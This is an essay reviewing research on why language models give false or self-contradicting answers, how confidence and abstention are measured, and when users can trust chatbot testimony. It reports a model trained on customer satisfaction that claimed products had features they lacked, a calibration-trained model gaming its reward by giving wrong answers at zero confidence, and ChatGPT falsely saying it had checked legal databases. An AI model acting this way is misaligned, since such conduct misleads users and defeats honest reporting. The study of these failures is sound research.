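*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but never separate the two causes in an experiment. We can't tell from their argument how many false answers would disappear if the grading changed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to decline to answer but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

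Experiments with the proposed grading have had mixed results. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*. According to Moon, it includes a test of four leading models, which declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

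A model can decline often without following the rule, as Moon's own test of 12 versions of small open models shows. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, though they should have declined more often if they were weighing their chances. They seem to have responded to the suggested reply rather than to their chances of being right.

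Giving the models the odds didn't help much. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold for answering and 0 means ignoring it, the models scored 0.037. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its decisions about ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

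Training on the rule also had odd effects. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%. The model answered about 1% of questions, but at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

Rewards for accurate confidence look more promising, but they need careful design. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of about 46 points. Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence cut the error to about 6 points, and 72% of the answers were right. A reward for calibration alone brought the error below 1 point, but almost none of the answers were right. The model had apparently learned to give wrong answers with a stated confidence of zero.

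Kalai and colleagues' argument best explains contradictions about obscure facts. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and picks one each time it is asked, it will almost always give different birthdays in two separate conversations. The argument explains the remark about the coat less well, because the latitudes of Rome and New York are common knowledge and the model had already given the right answer.

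### Comparing what a model believes with what it asserts

A model might also have the right information and assert something else. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took up Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and turned it into a number, the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation, over many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it. The index is close to 0 if the model consistently asserts what it believes (*r* near 1) or consistently asserts the opposite (*r* near −1), because in both cases its claims depend on its beliefs. An index near 1 means that the model's beliefs make little difference to its claims.

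Liang and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated shop. The model received a list of product features that the customer couldn't see, and the customer asked about one feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. They compared small Llama models before and after training on feedback that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

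| What the model's list showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

This depends on how they measured belief. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the product and used the probability of the first token of its reply. This measures another answer by the same model, so it is closer to the model's behaviour than a probe of its activations would be. Training that changes how a model talks to customers could also change how it answers multiple-choice questions, and Moon's results suggest it often makes those probabilities more extreme.

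The index has another weakness, which would remain even if the measure of belief were perfect. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature exists whenever its belief is above some threshold. Its beliefs then completely determine its claims. But if *q* is the share of statements it asserts, the index is:

1 − √[3*q*(1 − *q*)]

Across the three rows of the table, the model claimed the feature an average of about 40% of the time before training and 83% afterwards. In this invented case, that change alone would raise the index from about 0.15 to 0.35. The reported index comes from a different set of shop scenarios, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. Still, part of the reported rise may have occurred because the model needed less evidence to make a claim, not because it had stopped using its beliefs.

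The paper also reports an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on other sales tasks, but these figures are hard to interpret. A table lists a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would give an index of 0.52. The researchers also used only cases where the product had a flaw, so the models' beliefs may have varied little, and a correlation can't be strong if one of the two quantities hardly varies.

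The claims about products are better evidence than the index, because they don't require any measure of belief. The model was told that the product lacked the feature, but after training it claimed two-thirds of the time that the product had it. The information still had some influence, since the model made the claim more often when it was true. Training can therefore weaken the link between what a model has been told and what it asserts. Ordinary post-training may have a smaller effect, because this training rewarded only the customer's immediate satisfaction.

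There is also evidence that a model's inner state influences what it says. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o could decline to answer any of 1,000 questions. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its answer, measured separately, was a far better predictor of whether it would decline than the question's difficulty was. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that capable models' stated probabilities predict their choices. How strongly the inner state influences what a model says depends on the training and on what the user has asked for.

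### Why a reversal sounds as sure as the first answer

A rational person can be 95% sure that Rome is further north and later be 95% sure that New York is, but this should be rare. Before hearing any new evidence, her credence in New York should equal the average of the credences she might end up with. If *r* is the probability that she will become 95% sure of New York, her present credence in it must be at least 0.95*r*. That credence is only 0.05, so:

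*r* ≤ 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5.3%

A speaker who is 95% sure should expect to become equally sure of the opposite at most once in 19 times. A model that reverses itself often can't have had well-founded credences of 95%, however reasonable each answer looks by itself. Its confidence is also too high on average, because exactly one of two opposite answers to a yes-or-no question is right. If it states 95% confidence in both, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 45 percentage points.

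Models probably contradict themselves with confidence partly because they learn assured wording as a style. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. A model trained this way would use the same tone before and after reversing an answer, because that tone scores well. The raters' preference is well supported, but its role in confident reversals is an inference. An experiment could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for assured wording, then challenging their answers.

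Training on ordinary text could have a similar effect, though this is also an inference. When people correct themselves in writing, they have usually checked, so they state the correction flatly. A model that has learned this pattern would follow "You're right, I apologise" with a firm statement even though it hadn't checked anything.

Nothing in the way a model generates text requires it to be less confident in a new answer that contradicts its earlier one, although Kumaran's experiments showed that models are more likely to keep an answer they can see. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the overconfidence can extend beyond wording, since the probabilities of their models' new answers were also too high.

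Hedged wording can be just as unreliable. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the training made both vague qualifiers and unsupported claims more common. Before the training, one model told a customer that the screen type of two televisions wasn't specified. Afterwards, it replied that they "could potentially deliver" a better picture with deeper blacks. "Potentially" made the reply sound careful, but the customer no longer learned that the information was missing.

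## When to trust what a model says

Most people who know that Rome is further north than New York learned it from a teacher, a book or a friend, rather than by measuring latitudes themselves. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for almost anything people tell one another in speech or writing. They disagree about what a person needs before she can reasonably believe it.

### Taking someone's word

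According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on more testimony. This view goes back to David Hume. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless she has a reason to doubt it, much as she may believe what she sees.

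Both views have trouble with some cases. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel can reasonably believe the answer without evidence that the stranger is honest. A three-year-old learns from his parents long before he can check what they say. But it seems gullible to believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counts against him. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason either to doubt the report or to believe it. Some philosophers combine the two views and require only modest reasons from the hearer, as long as the speaker really is reliable.

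The dispute matters less for trusting chat models than one might expect, because even a non-reductionist stops believing by default once she has a reason for doubt. The mere possibility of a mistake isn't enough, or nobody could take anyone's word for anything. But a user who has read in one conversation that Rome is further north than New York, and then the opposite, has a specific reason to doubt both claims. On either view, she needs a further reason before she believes one of them.

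A reductionist would look for a track record. A person's record has to be on the relevant subject, since a friend who is reliable about pets may be unreliable about politics. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that a chatbot's record is even harder to use. Its accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, companies change their models between visits, and a good record for ChatGPT is no evidence about Gemini. If a model stops giving a well-known wrong answer, it may have improved overall, or its developer may have fixed only that answer.

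Magnus also warns against judging a claim by its style, since a model can write like a physicist whether or not the physics is right. He goes further and says that a chatbot has no model of anything except discourse. The experiments with probes make that hard to accept as it stands, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

If non-reductionists about testimony are right, a hearer needs a special reason to believe an instrument but not to believe a speaker. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises the philosopher Billy Wheeler's argument that some robots can give testimony because people can trust them as sources of knowledge. Calling something a speaker rather than an instrument also affects blame, because we hold speakers responsible for falsehoods but don't hold a broken thermometer responsible for a wrong reading.

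Most philosophers reserve the term "testimony" for people. On the usual view, someone who testifies intends to tell the hearer something, is responsible for its truth, and is the kind of being one can trust. Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions: the output expresses a claim, no other human is directly involved in producing or delivering it, and it seems to the user like something a person would say. The remark about the coat meets all three, but that doesn't settle whether the user should believe it.

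Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that chat models fail both as speakers and as instruments. He thinks that to trust a person as an informant, we need them to tell us what they believe to be true. He cites Lackey's case of a schoolteacher who teaches evolution very well but privately rejects it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, yet a pupil who found out would feel betrayed. In Pritchard's view, a language model differs even from this teacher, because it doesn't understand its own words and so can neither believe nor disbelieve them. That claim is disputed, like others about belief in models, but users often don't need to settle it, since the pupils learn evolution just as accurately as they would from a teacher who believed it.

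He objects to models as instruments because their accuracy is fragile. A parachute that opens 99% of the time might have a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. A skydiver shouldn't trust it, because even a jump that went well could easily have gone wrong. Philosophers call such an outcome unsafe. Randomly sampled answers can be unsafe too, because a user who gets the right answer could easily have got a wrong one. The objection is weaker when a model answers correctly in every new conversation, however the user words the question. Safety varies from question to question, so it doesn't support a single verdict on generative AI.

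Petruzella (2026) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed at evasive answers, none of which people normally do with a thermometer. He concludes that users already treat models as informants, and that they have no principled reason to stop when a model describes its inner states. He is arguing only for consistency, and doesn't claim that such descriptions deserve much belief. But a user who asks "are you sure?" may instead be treating the model as an instrument, and testing whether its answer changes.

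Several philosophers look for a position between saying that chatbots make assertions and saying that they don't. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong arguments on both sides and calls chatbots proto-assertors. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks their outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe, and that people can still gain knowledge from them, somewhat as they do from scientific instruments. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss using AI systems to make assertions on people's behalf, which would at least give the user someone to hold responsible. On any of these views, the user still needs to know how accurate the system is on questions like hers.

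### Inherited constraint and live correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks what could expose a wrong answer and change it. Geographers have spent centuries measuring latitudes and correcting one another's maps, and their writing reflects those corrections. A model trained on that writing inherits some of its accuracy, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. This depends on what the writers were trying to get right. Propagandists also revise their work constantly, but to make it more persuasive, and a model can inherit that persuasiveness too.

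Inherited accuracy is enough for facts that don't change, such as the latitude of Rome. If a user asks whether New York is colder than Rome today, a model working only from its weights can write a plausible temperature, but today's weather can't affect its answer. Connecting the model to a weather service lets it, which gives the system what Reynolds calls live answerability. Training a model against an automatic checker may reduce its arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't provide live answerability, because the checker no longer catches mistakes once training ends.

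A connection to the facts doesn't guarantee live correction. Reynolds lists five requirements, which in this example are:

- The current temperatures reach the system.
- The system can register that its draft answer conflicts with them.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the model's own mistake.
- The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The answer changes in time to be useful.

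He illustrates the last one with a thermometer whose monitor correctly warns that the readings have drifted, while everyone ignores the warnings.

Whether to trust an answer depends on the model together with any records, tools, checkers and human reviewers that can affect that answer. Reynolds calls this combination an arrangement. The same model may be a good source on today's weather in one product and a bad one in another. A user who checks an answer before acting on it is part of the arrangement, but a correction she types into an ordinary chat affects only that chat.

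Hicks, Humphries and Slater blame models' false answers on indifference to truth, but Reynolds points to a missing route from the facts to the answer, which engineers can sometimes supply, for example with a search tool. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that such additions bring a model closer to knowing anything, but they can still agree that a search tool makes its answers more accurate. Their account and Reynolds's differ on whether the model itself is the right thing to judge.

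### Whether each tool helps where it should

Reynolds predicts that a tool should help mainly with tasks where the model lacks what the tool supplies. Search supplies records, so it should help with recent or obscure facts. Running code supplies calculations and test results. Self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one, supplies no new facts. It should help when a model's reasoning goes wrong differently each time, but do little when the model has the facts wrong.

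Reynolds proposes testing this on medical questions, with a system that can use a search tool and a measuring device. He predicts that search will help with questions that published guidelines answer, and the device with questions about a particular patient's current condition. If search alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would be evidence against the theory. He reports no results from real systems, but older experiments are relevant to parts of the prediction.

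In a study published in 2022, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested language models with and without search on about 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Search helped most with the obscure subjects. On famous ones, large models did about as well without it, and an unhelpful passage sometimes led a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools with document search still hallucinated on 17–33% of questions. Reynolds expects such failures when a search returns an outdated or incomplete record, or a passage that only resembles the answer.

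The evidence on code is clearer. In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex solve school arithmetic problems either by reasoning in words or by writing a program for a computer to run. The programs were right 72.0% of the time and the reasoning 65.6%. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with reasoning in words. Only the calculations had become harder, so code helped most with calculation, which a computer does better than the model.

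Xuezhi Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that self-consistency raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics but by only 3.9 points on a set of science questions. This also fits the prediction, though the models already did better on the science questions and had less room to improve.

These results fit the theory, but Reynolds acknowledges that a simpler explanation, that a tool helps when it supplies information the task needs, predicts much the same pattern. He thinks the two explanations should make different predictions about checkers. According to the theory, two checkers with the same information and accuracy should differ in usefulness if one tends to repeat the model's mistakes.

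### What a retraction tells the user

When a model says "You're right, I was mistaken", the user may think it has found an error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The user then challenges every answer without giving a reason, and the model retracts 240 of the 800 right answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

| After the challenge | Originally right | Originally wrong | Share right |
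|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| Maintained | 560 | 80 | 88% |

A retracted answer is still right two times out of three, even though the model is twice as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one. It retracts more right answers in total because it started with four times as many of them. In odds, the calculation is:

(0.80/0.20) × (0.30/0.60) = 2 to 1 in favour of the original answer

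A retracted answer would be more likely wrong than right only if this model retracted wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. If these were yes-or-no questions and the user always accepted the model's final answer, she would end up with 680 right answers instead of 800. If the questions were harder and the model was right only half the time at first, the same retraction rates would give a retracted answer a one-in-three chance of being right.

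A model's reason for retracting an answer can matter much more than the retraction itself. Suppose that instead of objecting, the user has the model look up each answer, and it then retracts 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A retracted answer is now right only 18% of the time, and a maintained one 97%. The model could apologize in the same words whether it had looked the answer up or only met an objection. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies by echoing what people say, so an apology is poor evidence that the model has checked anything.

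The same goes for a model's claim to have checked something. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gives two conditions, reference and causation, for treating a model's statements about itself as evidence. To meet them, "I double-checked" must refer to a real check, and that check must have caused the statement. A user can sometimes confirm the check, because many products list the searches or programs the system has run.

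### Checks that a user can make

A fresh conversation removes anything in the transcript that may have pushed the model towards its answer. This was enough for four models in the Arizona experiment to correct all their mistakes. For the question about Rome, the user should ask only which city is further north, without mentioning coats or her earlier argument. She may also need to turn off saved memory, if the product has it, so that nothing carries over from earlier conversations. A fresh conversation can't fix a mistake that comes from the model's weights.

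The wording of the question also matters. "New York is further north than Rome, isn't it?" invites agreement, while "Which is further north, Rome or New York?" doesn't suggest an answer. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer reduced one model's accuracy by up to 27%. Neutral wording avoids errors caused by the user's suggestion, but not errors from other sources.

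Asking several times can show whether an answer was a lucky or unlucky draw. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a way of measuring this called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Rome" and "It's Rome" count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then:

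semantic entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0. Seven answers of Rome and three of New York have an entropy of 0.61, and ten different birthdays have 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that didn't group answers by meaning. A user can do something similar by asking the same question in five separate chats and comparing the answers.

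Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary mistakes, which change from one sample to the next. They didn't expect it to catch mistakes that the model makes every time. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to 800 of 1,000 questions, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 100, and gives varying answers to the rest. A user who believes only unanimous answers will discard the last 100 questions and accept answers to the other 900, about 89% of them correct, whether she asks each question five times or 50.

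Checking an answer with a second model may not help much either. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 questions and right on about 640, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they share 150 of their mistakes, they are right only 83% of the time when they agree, compared with 80% for either model alone. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues reported that on one large set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models learn from much of the same text, so we should expect some of their mistakes to overlap.

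To catch a consistent mistake, the user needs a source whose errors have a different origin, such as an atlas, a calculator or someone who knows the subject. A link in the model's answer may lead to one, but she has to open it. Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines in 2023 and found that only about three-quarters of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Newer products may do better. Opening the link shows whether the source exists and supports the model's answer, but not whether the source is right. Several websites may have copied the same mistake from one another.

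Restarting a long chat helps when the model seems stuck on an early guess, as GPT-4o was in the snowball experiments. It is safer for the user to write out the details for the new chat herself. If she pastes in the model's summary of the old chat without reading it carefully, she may carry over a false claim, such as "New York is well to the north of Rome", along with her hotel bookings.

### How well people judge a model's answers

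Most users don't run these checks on most answers, so it matters how well they can judge an answer by reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to the answers.

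Given one right and one wrong answer, the participants would have been more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

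On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, and someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions would expect better.

People were more confident after reading GPT-3.5's long explanations (typically 115 words) than its short ones (typically 34 words), and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Yet they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (54%) than with no explanation (57%).

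People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The researchers chose these phrases regardless of how sure the model was. When they selected only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's own probability, people were noticeably better at judging the answers. A hedge therefore helps if the model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but hedging every answer just makes users trust all of them less.

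Even the better-matched hedges didn't help people answer more questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to do better, so a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

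Later experiments, also with non-experts, suggest what else might help. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The following year, Kim's group found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on the system's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In the coat example, the contradiction at least gave the user a reason to check an atlas. If the model had consistently said that New York was further north, she would probably have believed it.
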